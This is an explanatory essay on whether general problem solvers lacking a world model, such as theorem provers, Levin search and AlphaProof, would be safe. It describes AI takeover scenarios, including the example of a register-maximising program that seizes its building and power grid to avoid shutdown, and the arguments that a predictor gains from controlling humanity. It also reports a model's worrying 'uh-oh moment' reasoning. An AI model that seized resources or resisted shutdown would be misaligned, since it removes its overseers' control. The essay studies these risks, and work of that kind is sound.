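# The safety of general problem solvers without a built-in world model

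## What it means for a problem solver to have no world model

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) call for a system that can solve hard problems but has no knowledge of the world. The usual example comes from pure mathematics. Suppose mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that every non-trivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2. They write the conjecture in a formal language and give it to a program, along with some axioms and rules of inference. The program has data about symbols and about which strings of symbols can be derived from which others, but none about computers, electricity or mathematicians. If it finds a proof, a second, much simpler program checks the proof line by line.

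A problem solver with no world model could be extremely capable and still contain nothing that refers to the people who run it. Writers on AI safety have disagreed for well over a decade about how much protection this gives, partly because they use terms loosely.

### The parts of a problem solver

A *problem solver*, or solver for short, is a system that takes a stated problem and returns a candidate solution. A *formal problem* is one whose statement is so exact that a program can decide whether a proposed solution is correct. The program that decides is the *checker*, and the exact statement of what counts as a solution is the *specification*. If *p* is the problem and *C* the checker, the solver's whole job is to find some *x* for which

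$$C(p, x) = 1,$$

where 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject".

A person nearly always supplies *p*, and the solver searches by generating candidates and using what it can compute about the bad ones to choose better ones. It passes candidates to the checker until one is accepted, and that one goes to the person who asked. Almost all the difficulty is in the search. The checker can be a short program that people read and understand, but it enforces only what the specification contains, so it accepts a correct proof of a misstated theorem.

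The *output channel* is every way the solver's computation can affect things outside it. The designers intend it to be only the accepted answer. But a running computer also draws power, gives off heat and takes a measurable time to finish, so the real output channel is wider than the intended one.

Three other terms are common in this literature. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. *Tool AI* computes and displays answers or plans and leaves acting on them to people. An *agent* chooses actions for their expected effects on its environment. "Oracle" and "tool AI" describe a system's output, not whether it contains a world model. An oracle may have been trained on every book ever printed, or it may contain very little information about the world, as the Riemann program does.

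Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (an AI risk research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an oracle, a system that only answers questions, still needs goals in order to decide how to think. If so, the case for its safety cannot rest on its having no goals. He argued that an oracle has to plan how to acquire knowledge, pick one answer from an enormous number of possible responses and, if it is to become very capable, improve its own code. In his view, people overlook this because answering "7:30" when someone asks the time does not feel like pursuing anything. He allowed that one could quibble about the word "goal", but held that the system must still optimise, whatever we call it.

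He seems right about this, and the point also applies to the Riemann program. It picks proof steps for their expected effect on what remains to be proved, so it is an agent by the definition above, and its environment is a proof checker. Because it has a goal, the case for its safety has to be that it neither pursues nor can represent anything outside the proof.

### Two senses of "world model"

A *world model* is an internal model that predicts what follows from which actions. The trouble is the word "world". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models of system dynamics alike. Zhu's own definition is broad: a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or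 decision-making. The mathematics behind it is a single distribution,

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e),$$

which gives the next state of the environment *e* from its present state *s* and the action *a*.

Whether a solver has a world model depends on what *e* is. One option is the *task environment*, the setting in which the solver's moves have effects. For a theorem prover, this is the proof checker. The state is the list of statements still to prove, an action is a proof step, and the next state is the list that remains after that step. For a chess program, the task environment is the board. A model of the task environment predicts the next list or the next position. Designers often supply this model as code, since the rules are short and exact, so the solver can predict the results of its own moves perfectly from the start.

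A model of the real world has the same mathematical form, but its state includes the computer that runs the solver, the building around it and the people who will read the answer. A solver would need such a model to predict that an output will persuade its reader, or that an operator is about to switch the computer off.

"No world model" has to mean "no model of the real world", because excluding models of anything at all would rule out nearly every useful solver. Zhu observes that a system can learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, without an explicit model of its environment, but that choosing well often requires the system to capture the relevant dynamics implicitly. For example, it is hard to imagine a strong chess program that doesn't represent the rules of chess in some form.

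The two senses can also overlap. If the task is to repair software on a live server, the task environment includes real files, network connections and other users, so a good model of the task is also a partial model of the world. The two senses are easier to separate for proof checkers and board games, because a complete description of them fits on a few pages and mentions nothing physical.

### Three designs that people confuse

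A problem solver has no built-in world model if its designers don't supply one, as code or as training data, before giving it problems. Some designs may still learn one afterwards, so it matters a great deal which design is meant.

The strictest design never receives real-world data. Its designers give it formal problems and the rules of the task environment, and it gets any further experience from its own attempts, as when a program improves at a board game by playing against itself. The Riemann program is of this kind. This condition is hard to meet if the solver is to be useful. An engineer who wants a better wing has to give the solver the equations of airflow, the strength of aluminium and the limits on weight. These are all facts about the real world, even when written formally.

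A second design starts with no real-world data and is at first as ignorant as the strict solver, but its designers let it learn from measurements, experimental results or user reactions. In Zhu's account of sequential decisions, an agent that does not know which environment it is in can infer the relevant facts from its history of observations and actions. The solver's initial ignorance therefore does not guarantee that it will still be ignorant after a million problems.

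The third design, which includes present language models, learns from human text before anyone gives it a problem. Next-word prediction isn't intended to produce a world model, but human writing is full of events, actions and their consequences. Zhu argues that this training can implicitly teach a model what follows from an action, which action someone would take, and which action must have led from one situation to another. A developer can put such a model into the layout described above, give it only formal theorems and pass every answer through a checker. The checker controls which answers come out, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned about computers, laboratories and people. A language model that proves theorems is therefore good evidence of how far checkable search can go, but much weaker evidence of how a solver without a world model would behave.

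### Where the question came from

Around 2011, a user called cousin_it posted the best-known version of the question on LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared. The post, *How much friendliness is enough*, starts from two problems that Yudkowsky thought any safe AI project had to solve. The first was to define what is good for humanity as a mathematical function. Yudkowsky's step towards this was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The second was to build an AI that provably keeps its goals as it repeatedly rewrites itself.

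cousin_it accepted that stable goals were necessary and doubted the rest. If the task is to design a faster and more efficient aeroplane, why should the designer have to understand that humans dislike boredom? The post then set two requests side by side. One asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and adds that the system should stay in its box, meaning the closed computer it runs on. The other asks the system to do whatever humanity's extrapolated volition wants. cousin_it did not claim that the first was easy to formalise, only that it looked easier than the second.

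Some readers disagreed even with that and thought the two were about equally difficult. Their position makes more sense when the first request is split into its two parts. "Output a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is a formal problem that mathematicians know how to write, while "Stay in your box" is about the real world. *Dreams of Friendliness* had already described the difficulty of turning a clause like this into a goal. A hard drive that spins while the machine thinks has gravitational effects on the next room, so the machine cannot obey a literal ban on outside effects. A ban on effects "except by answering questions" requires a definition of which effects are answers, and there is no such definition in physics.

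Designers of a solver without a world model don't have to write the second clause. They rely on the solver having no concept of a box, or of anything outside one, and therefore no plans to leave. This replaces the hard specification problem Yudkowsky described with a factual claim about what the solver's ignorance prevents, which may be false.

Among the other commenters on the post, one thought that the standard axioms of set theory might not settle the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested a time limit on the request. Another called the proof task a special case of narrow AI, the kind that does one job, and doubted that it needed general intelligence. Several said that a harmless solver does nothing to stop somebody else from building a harmful agent. That last objection may well be correct, but it concerns whether such a solver would be enough to protect anyone, not whether the solver itself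 is safe.

One commenter in the thread suggested that a limited intelligence able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might also solve some protein-folding problems. A sceptic replied that anything so capable would probably be just as dangerous, though one could only guess without an actual design. A response to the sceptic argued that computers already help to design aircraft and are not dangerous at all, and that machines which solve such problems seem far easier to build than machines which understand that the real world exists and try to take it over. Someone added that programs had already answered open mathematical questions. The sceptic then agreed that useful and non-dangerous programs exist, but said the discussion had presumably been about AI capable of open-ended planning.

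That concession helps locate the disagreement, which was over whether problem-solving ability can keep growing without turning into open-ended planning. Nobody in the thread thought an aircraft-design program would seize power, nor did anyone give a reason why a planner that takes the whole world into account should be harmless. Existing software could not settle the question because it was weak at the time.

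### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a better-known proposal in May 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute. He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps was his example of a tool: it works out a route and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive. He sketched a general version in a few lines of code. In symbols, the system takes a large body of data *D* about the world and searches for the action

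$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; U\big(f(a, D)\big),$$

where *f* predicts the outcome of an action and *U* scores that outcome by what the user asked for. It then reports *a\** together with its expected consequences, and does nothing else.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody had explained how four parts of this sketch would work: inferring what the user wants, modeling the world, finding good actions without trying them all, and explaining the result to a person. In his view, these parts raise much the same difficulties in a tool as in an agent, because a designer has to translate the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics about users and their beliefs.

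Readers sometimes take this as an argument against safe problem solvers in general. It isn't one, or not directly. Karnofsky's tool has a real-world model at its centre, and three of the four unexplained parts drop out when the problem is formal. The specification stands in for a grasp of the user's wishes. The checker does the work of the predictions, since the solver need only find an *x* that passes. And the checker's verdict replaces the explanation, at least for someone who only needs to know that the proof is valid. The planner remains, and there Yudkowsky's warning carries over in full. He pointed to Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a given solution, yet researchers needed some thirty years to show that no position requires more than 20. An exact test for solutions does not make them easy to find. (For plans about the real world the missing parts come back, and planning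 oracles face Yudkowsky's objections in their original form.)

A newer proposal, "Scientist AI", takes the opposite approach and is meant to understand the real world as well as possible but pursue no goals in it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put it forward in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents. It consists of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on goal-directedness, intelligence (including knowledge and reasoning) and affordances, the range of things a system can do. Their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world.

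Tool AI reduces affordances to a display, Scientist AI mainly limits goal-directedness, and a solver without a world model gives up knowledge. Scientist AI would be far more useful than such a solver. It could help with medical research or estimate the harm that another AI's proposed action would do, and both tasks require knowledge of the world. But it also has problems that the solver would not have. A forecast about an election can change the election, so its designers would pose such questions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. They also concede that a person could turn the system into an agent by asking what to do next to reach some goal and feeding back the results of each action. A solver that has never received real-world data does not offer this shortcut, although its owner could still write a harmful aim into a specification.

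Whether to choose the ignorant solver over these alternatives depends on three questions. The first is whether ignorance of the real world prevents harm, given that the solver still searches hard and runs on a physical machine. The second is how much data about the real world a solver needs before it can do anything useful outside mathematics, and whether it still counts as ignorant once it has that data. The third is whether the first two answers apply to all problems, since they may hold for a short proof but fail for a problem that takes millions of steps, or for one, like the aeroplane, whose solution has to work in the physical world.

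## How a general solver can work without knowing the world

In theory, a solver can be fully general without knowing anything about the real world. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a single procedure that solves any formal problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and it takes only a constant factor longer than the fastest program for that problem. The constant is usually so large that the procedure is unusable on hard problems. Much of the later work on general solvers has tried to shrink this constant, and the most successful attempts have used text written by people.

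### Universal search

Levin later recalled where the idea came from. Andrey Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff had each used a universal machine, one that can run any program, to define how much information a string contains. Levin noticed that a similar construction gives an algorithm for any search problem that is optimal up to a constant factor. The procedure, now known as universal search or Levin search, goes like this:

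1. Run all possible programs in parallel. Give a program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long a fraction 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) of the computer's time, so that a 3-bit program gets one step in eight and a 10-bit program one step in 1,024.
2. Whenever a program halts, pass its output to the checker.
3. If the checker rejects the output, drop that program and carry on with the rest.
4. Stop at the first output that the checker accepts.

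The fractions must add up to no more than 1. They do if no program is the beginning of another program, which the designer can arrange by choosing a suitable programming language.

The cost follows almost at once. Suppose *q* outputs a correct solution, and let *t*(*q*) be the number of steps it needs, including the time to check its output. Since *q* gets one step in every 2^ℓ(*q*), the whole search has used about

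$$T \approx 2^{\ell(q)}\, t(q)$$

steps by the time *q* finishes, or fewer if some other program succeeds earlier. No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so a real implementation works in phases. In phase *i* it restarts every program of at most *i* bits and gives each one 2^(*i*−ℓ(*q*)) steps, which makes the whole phase cost at most 2^*i* steps. The program *q* succeeds in the first phase for which 2^*i* is at least 2^ℓ(*q*)·*t*(*q*). That phase costs less than twice this amount and all the earlier phases together cost less than that phase, so the restarts raise the bill by a factor of less than four.

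Suppose a solution program needs 1,000 steps. If it is 20 bits long, 2^20 is about a million, so the search takes about 10^9 steps, or about one second on a machine that does a billion steps per second. If it is 40 bits long, the search takes about 10^15 steps, or nearly 13 days. If it is 60 bits long, which is less than eight characters of ordinary text, the search takes more than 36,000 years.

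Nearly all the programs in the queue produce useless output, and only the checker can identify a solution, so the method needs a fast checker. If checking takes a million steps, the search time for the 20-bit program rises from 10^9 to 10^12 steps, even though the program itself runs as fast as before. *Towards Practical Universal Search* (Schaul and Schmidhuber, 2010) describes this setting, in which nothing is known about the problem except that there is a fast way to verify solutions.

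So universal search has no built-in model of the real world, and it doesn't even have one of the task environment, because it never predicts what a candidate will do before trying it. (It also runs whatever programs come up, and a long enough search may run hostile ones.)

### Attempts to shrink the constant

Marcus Hutter found a way to pay most of the cost only once. The algorithm that Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, constructed splits the computer's time three ways. A tenth goes to listing all formal proofs in order, looking for proofs that some program *q* meets the specification and finishes within some time bound *t_q*. Another tenth goes to working out those bounds for the input at hand, *x*. The remaining 80% runs whichever program currently has the best proven bound. The total time is at most

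$$5\, t_q(x) + d_q \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_q}(x) + c_q,$$

where the middle term covers the work of computing the bound. The factor of 2^ℓ(*q*) in front of the running time has become a 5.

However, the exponential is now in the constants, because the last one, *c_q*, grows like 2 to the power of the proof's length. It doesn't depend on the input, so it becomes negligible for large enough inputs, but a proof of only 500 bits, roughly 60 characters, pushes it past 2^500. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond that size make no sense within this universe, and treats both Levin's and Hutter's methods as academic exercises. Hutter's method covers more problems. For instance, it can speed up matrix multiplication, where Levin's does not help because Hutter knew of no way to check a product faster than computing it. Hutter admits that the theorem does not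 help at all with poorly specified problems.

Schmidhuber's system, OOPS, reuses earlier solutions. Universal search can divide its time according to any probability distribution *P* over programs, not just 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), and then takes about *t*(*q*)/*P*(*q*) steps. If experience raises the probability of the right program from 2^(−40) to 2^(−10), the search for the 1,000-step program falls from 10^15 steps to about a million. An earlier method raised the probability of any program that had worked, which could slow the search when the next problem was different. OOPS instead stores each successful program permanently. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and half on new programs, which may still copy and edit stored code. If the experience is useless, the search takes longer by only a small factor.

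Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2^*n* − 1 moves. Given a week on a personal computer, the system could not get past three disks. Schmidhuber then started it on thirty easier tasks, writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos for each *n* up to 30. It solved those in about 0.3 days by finding a short recursive program. Within a few more days it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi that worked for every size up to 30 disks, where the solution takes over a billion moves. The new program began with a few instructions that made the search more likely to try pieces of the earlier program, which sped it up about a thousandfold.

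This run used no facts about the physical world, but Schmidhuber supplied a lot of knowledge about the task: special instructions for moving a disk and swapping pegs, extra probability for those instructions, and the order of the training problems. OOPS does not invent easier practice problems when it is given only a hard one.

### No free lunch, and why simplicity helps

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general solvers. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in 1997 that if every possible problem is equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average. *Social Algorithms* (2018) points out that this holds only if no algorithm tests the same candidate twice. For example, if exactly one string out of a million is correct, and each is equally likely to be the correct one, every order of testing takes about 500,000 tests on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems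 of supervised learning* (2022) describes a matching result for learning from examples. For any given level of error, every learning algorithm has that much error in the same number of possible situations.

The No Free Lunch theorems don't show that a solver must know facts about the world to beat random guessing, because they assume that all problems are equally likely, and under that assumption almost every problem is pure noise. There are fewer than 2^(*n*−*k*) programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so fewer than one in 2^*k* of all *n*-bit strings can come from a program more than *k* bits shorter than the string. For *k* = 10, that is less than one string in a thousand. A typical checker for a million candidates would therefore be a list of a million random verdicts with no shorter description, and nobody would write down such a problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*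 (2023) contrasts uniformly drawn data, almost none of which can be compressed much, with the highly compressible datasets that people use. Schmidhuber goes further and claims that nearly all of computer science deals with comparatively few, untypical sets of problems that have regularities to exploit.

Universal search tries short programs first, which in effect assumes that the problem has some regularity. If that assumption is wrong, the search takes longer, but the checker still rejects every wrong answer.

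That the problems people pose have structure is itself a fact about the world, but it gives the solver very little information. It determines only the order in which the solver tries programs, and that order would be the same if there were no computers or people for the solver to know about. The programming language is a more serious concern, because a program counts as short only relative to the instructions available. If the language has built-in commands for chemical bonds, programs about molecules become short, and the designers have supplied facts about the real world through the language instead of as data.

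A problem can be hard even when the theorems don't apply to it. For any formal problem whose solution is a finite string, there is a short program that tries all strings in turn, but it may run for longer than the universe has existed. Universal search takes longer when the program it needs to find is longer or slower, and some problems that can be stated in one line may have no program that is both short and fast.

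### What learning adds

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, worked out how much a solver can gain from experience when it has a checker. They point out that a system could prove theorems by listing every possible proof without having studied any mathematics. Training data therefore can't make such a solver more accurate in the end, only faster. The largest possible gain is

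$$\log_2 \text{speed-up} = I(h : D),$$

where *D* is the training data, *h* is the solution and *I* is the number of bits of information that they share. Thirty shared bits would make the search about a billion times faster.

The formula only requires the shared information to be about solutions. If the task is to prove theorems, that information can consist entirely of tricks for proving theorems, with nothing about laboratories or human psychology. But Achille and Soatto also give a reason to expect that designers will want to include more. They prove that the speed-up can't exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data, so more data from a simple source eventually stops helping. They also argue that a solver benefits from memorising facts that were irrelevant in training, because those facts may be useful later. Human text comes from an extraordinarily complex source and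 contains many such facts.

Still, the limit is high for data from a simple source. A rulebook and training program that total 10,000 bits would allow a speed-up of up to 2^10,000, far more than anyone could use. This is only an upper bound, and it does not show how much computation it would take to get near it. The evidence on that question comes from existing systems.

The best-known example is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its designers supplied the rules of a board game and a neural network with random starting weights, but no human games. The network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A tree search then uses the rules to look ahead, mostly along moves the network rates highly, and so usually picks better moves than the network would alone. AlphaZero played against itself this way, and after each batch of games it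 adjusted the network to better predict the search's chosen moves and the games' results.

The same design reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), all earlier strong chess and shogi programs had relied on hand-written knowledge of the game. The learning method worked for all three games, but each game needed its own training run, and a network trained on shogi could not play Go well. AlphaZero also learned almost nothing about the real world, because it processed only board positions and game results.

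### AlphaProof and its reading

The same recipe applied to mathematics produces something close to the Riemann program imagined at the start. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that finds proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step.

The states and actions are those of the theorem prover described earlier, and each proof step in Lean is a "tactic". AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so it learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic splits the problem into several parts, the score depends only on the part with the longest proof, which encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search tries the suggestions. AlphaProof doesn't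 need to learn how Lean behaves, because it can run Lean to see what any tactic does.

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, then plays the role of self-play in AlphaZero. The system tries to prove or disprove many formal statements, and the network learns from every attempt that Lean accepts. Hubert and colleagues used about 80,000 TPU-days (days of computing time on specialised chips) for this stage. By the end, learning had replaced much of the enumeration. The system could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of tree search per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search.

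For especially hard problems, AlphaProof repeats the whole training process on variants of the one problem it is trying to solve. Hubert and colleagues measured how much each extra investment of computing time helped:

| Average computing time per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved (no geometry) | Putnam competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
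| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of this extra training on each. One was the competition's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

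The network did learn from human writing. Before it attempted any proofs, it trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of publicly available code and mathematical text, going over it roughly 50 times. It then learned to imitate some 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written formal proofs. Hubert and colleagues call the first stage an essential foundation because the formal datasets are much smaller.

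AlphaProof's practice problems also drew on human text. AlphaZero always starts from the same opening position, but a theorem prover needs many different theorems to practise on. A version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong; in a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right on its first try. The errors hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. At the Olympiad, human experts translated the problems. When a problem asked for a specific answer, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Gemini also wrote many of the practice variants.

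Gemini has learned a great deal about the real world, but it passes only formal statements to the prover, and these contain little or nothing about people or machines. By contrast, the prover's own network was trained directly on the 300 billion tokens. Public code constantly refers to files, networks and user accounts, and mathematical text includes word problems about trains and money. Success on Olympiad problems doesn't show how much of this the network retained, but the network wasn't designed to be ignorant of the world. AlphaProof therefore belongs with the systems that learn from human text before they get any problems, even though nearly everything it did afterwards took place inside a proof checker.

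### "Zero data" for language models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Absolute Zero* to have removed the human-made practice problems as well. They trained a language model that sets its own tasks and then solves them. Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model sees part of this and must supply the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and serves as the checker.

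The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model sets a task, its reward depends on how often it can solve that task itself. If the average success rate is *r*, the reward for a valid task is

$$R_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r = 0 \text{ or } r = 1,\\ 1 - r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A task that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 7/8, while one that it always or never solves gets none. This pushes the model towards tasks that it can only just solve. Schmidhuber conceded that OOPS depended on a person to choose a helpful sequence of problems, and this reward partly addresses that weakness.

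Zhao and colleagues provided only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Their best model with 7 billion parameters improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected examples. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though every practice task was about code.

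The "zero" in the name is misleading, however, because it refers only to task data. The training procedure still requires a pretrained language model. Zhao and colleagues used models from the Qwen and Llama families, which had learned from enormous amounts of human text before self-play began.

The paper's results suggest that much of the gain depends on this earlier learning. Among Qwen models specialised for code, the gain grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Yet a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than a third of what the slightly smaller Qwen model gained from the same procedure. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, tuned by its makers to follow instructions, also scores 46.7 on the same average without this procedure. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from bringing out abilities that the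 base model already had.

Two details show that these models know a good deal about the world outside their tasks. Zhao and colleagues rejected programs that used certain Python packages, including ones that give access to the computer's operating system and files, because running them might do harm. They also report that the Llama version occasionally produced a worrying chain of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment". All of its practice tasks were about small programs, so these ideas most likely came from the text it was originally trained on.

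### Is any solver both general and ignorant?

Universal search shows that a general solver without a built-in world model is logically possible. It accepts any formal problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and its designers need not tell it anything about the real world. In practice it works only when a very short program produces the solution. OOPS is better at building on its earlier solutions, but it has solved only toy puzzles, with a good deal of help from its designer.

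AlphaZero is very strong without any knowledge of the world, but only in the game it has trained on. AlphaProof handles a wide range of competition problems in algebra and number theory, though it solved only about a fifth of the past Olympiad problems in combinatorics, even with the extra training. It works with a fixed library of mathematical concepts, and Hubert and colleagues regard inventing new ones as an unsolved problem. The Absolute Zero models are broader still, since the underlying language model can attempt almost any task that can be put into words. The more general systems also learn from more human text, and none of the three is general, practical and without knowledge of the world.

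This pattern doesn't prove that a practical general solver needs knowledge of the world. Human text gives a prover methods of reasoning and interesting problems. It also contains facts about people and computers, which developers have had little reason to remove. Removing them wouldn't help a developer win an Olympiad medal, and starting from existing text is much easier than rediscovering algebra by trial and error. Whether synthetic data could supply the methods without the facts is an empirical question.

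For now, though, the available evidence is weak. AlphaZero and similar game players are capable solvers that have never received real-world data, but they are too narrow to show much about general problem-solving. The more general systems have all been trained on human text, so they are also weak evidence, for the reason given earlier.

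## Why ignorance of the world might make a solver safe

Nobody can yet test a practical solver that is both general and ignorant of the world, so the case for its safety rests on an argument:

1. To seize resources, deceive people or resist shutdown, a system has to carry out a plan that works through causes in the real world.
2. To make such a plan, it needs a model of those causes.
3. The solver has no such model.
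4. Therefore the solver will not do any of these things.

The second premise is the hardest to dispute. Of all the strings a program could output, hardly any would take over a power grid, and a system that knows nothing about power grids has no way to pick them out. The other two premises are weaker, because a system may arrive at harmful behaviour without planning it, and a solver that starts out ignorant may later learn about the world. The conclusion also doesn't cover harm that the solver's owner does with a correct answer.

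### Limited actions and limited models

Chess programs are the most familiar evidence for the argument. At each turn, a chess program chooses

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} V\big(T(s,a)\big),$$

where *s* is the position, *A*(*s*) is the set of legal moves, *T* applies the rules to give the position after a move, and *V* estimates the chance of winning from there. Programs of this kind have played far better than any human for many years. They have never tried to distract an opponent or get hold of a faster computer. Their play improved because they searched deeper and estimated positions better, and neither change adds anything to *A* or *T*.

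The formula limits both what the program can do and what it can predict. The limit on prediction probably contributes more to safety, though people tend to credit the limit on actions. A program that plays only legal moves but has a detailed model of its opponent and its owner could choose moves that unsettle a nervous player, or lose on purpose so that the owner keeps playing. A system that can only print text has few kinds of action, but its text can persuade readers to take many others. Restricting the actions is enough only if the designers have foreseen everything the permitted actions can cause. If *T* covers only the board, however, the search never takes any other effects into account.

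The same formula describes a chess program and a theorem prover, and it stays the same as the theorems get harder. This is a reply to the sceptic who says that chess programs are harmless because chess is small. However, the inside of *V* and the search may change once they are large and come from training instead of a programmer.

### Foresight and mere optimisation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explained why a limited model should help in the discussion under a forum post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). A running program, he pointed out, has two descriptions. In "Algorithm Land" there are variables and functions, and the program is sorting a list, say. In the "Real World" there are atoms, and transistors are switching on and off. He then distinguished three cases:

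- **No optimisation.** A rock's behaviour leads to good results, by whatever standard one picks, no more often than chance.
- **Level 1.** Good actions happen only by chance at first, but the system repeats them once they have worked. Bacteria evolve this way.
- **Level 2.** The system takes good actions more often than chance from the start, because it plans ahead, as humans do.

A chess program does Level 2 optimisation, but only in Algorithm Land. It has no model of the real world, so it cannot reason about real-world causes or use them in its plans. Byrnes gave the example of a program that maximises the number in register 94 of its computer. In the usual disaster story, the program hacks its memory to store the largest possible number, seizes the building and the power grid so that nobody can turn it off, and then builds bigger memory chips. Every step depends on real-world causes, and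 random operations would almost never produce the sequence.

Byrnes added that something important in one description is usually trivial in the other. A series of memory operations that makes the hardware emit radio signals might matter a lot to people nearby, but within the algorithm it is just a pointless series of reads and writes. A brilliant chess move is physically just another pattern of switching transistors. A program that searches hard for important things in Algorithm Land therefore has no particular tendency to find important things in the real world.

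Byrnes himself proposed a different system, an oracle that models the whole internet but has no concept of itself. He reasoned that a system needs two kinds of knowledge before it can plan to affect the world: what it is doing ("I wrote 0 into register X") and how that affects the outside world. His oracle would lack the first kind, while a solver without a world model lacks the second. One commenter agreed that the oracle would probably be safe but thought that nobody knew how to build it, since a system can predict the world better if it knows that it is part of the world. This difficulty hardly arises for a solver of formal problems, because knowing that it runs on a physical machine doesn't help it predict a proof checker.

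Another commenter thought that a superintelligence picked at random from all possible programs would probably be harmless, because it wouldn't care about atoms or being unplugged. But companies don't pick programs at random, and they have good economic reasons to build systems that model the real world and act on it.

### Why the smaller model should win

The argument from ignorance also needs the solver to stay ignorant while it learns. Cohen and Hutter give a reason to expect this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, although they were writing about a different kind of system, an imitation learner, which predicts what a human would do and then does it. They wanted to rebut an argument, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, that the goal guiding a predictor's thinking, like most goals, is easier to reach with complete control over humanity. This argument goes one step beyond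 his point about oracles.

Cohen and Hutter reply by comparing two models that the part of the system that directs attention might form of its own actions. In Model N, its actions affect only the computation that produces the prediction, and nothing after that computation ends. In Model M, they also affect the Earth, through the computer that runs them. Engineers build computers to follow the program exactly, so until a computation first affects the outside world, none of these actions has had a visible effect there. Both models therefore explain all the past data, but Model M is more complicated.

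Cohen and Hutter make the argument in words, but Bayes' rule shows its form. If *D* is the past data and Model M takes *k* more bits to describe, a learner that favours short descriptions gets

$$\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D \mid N)} \cdot \frac{P(M)}{P(N)} = 1 \cdot 2^{-k}.$$

With 50 extra bits, the odds against Model M are about 10^15 to one, and more data of the same kind will not change them.

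Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs extra information even if an imitation learner already has to know a great deal about the Earth, including the computer. Their reason is that a model for choosing actions has to predict the results of actions that the system will never take. A description of the Earth contains only what the computer really does. To compare options, Model M needs an additional rule, which physics does not supply, for finding the right computer within the Earth and changing its state to match each option.

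The gap is much wider for a solver that knows nothing of the Earth, because Model M would have to include the outside world as well as the link to it. But the argument depends on the solver's actions never having had a visible effect. Once a person chooses the next problem in response to the last answer, a model that includes the person will predict the next problem better than Model N. The argument also assumes a strong preference for simple explanations, which is easier to guarantee in an ideal Bayesian learner than in a large neural network.

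### BoMAI: a system with nothing to gain

A solver might find out about the world anyway. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which is meant to be safe even if it understands the outside world perfectly.

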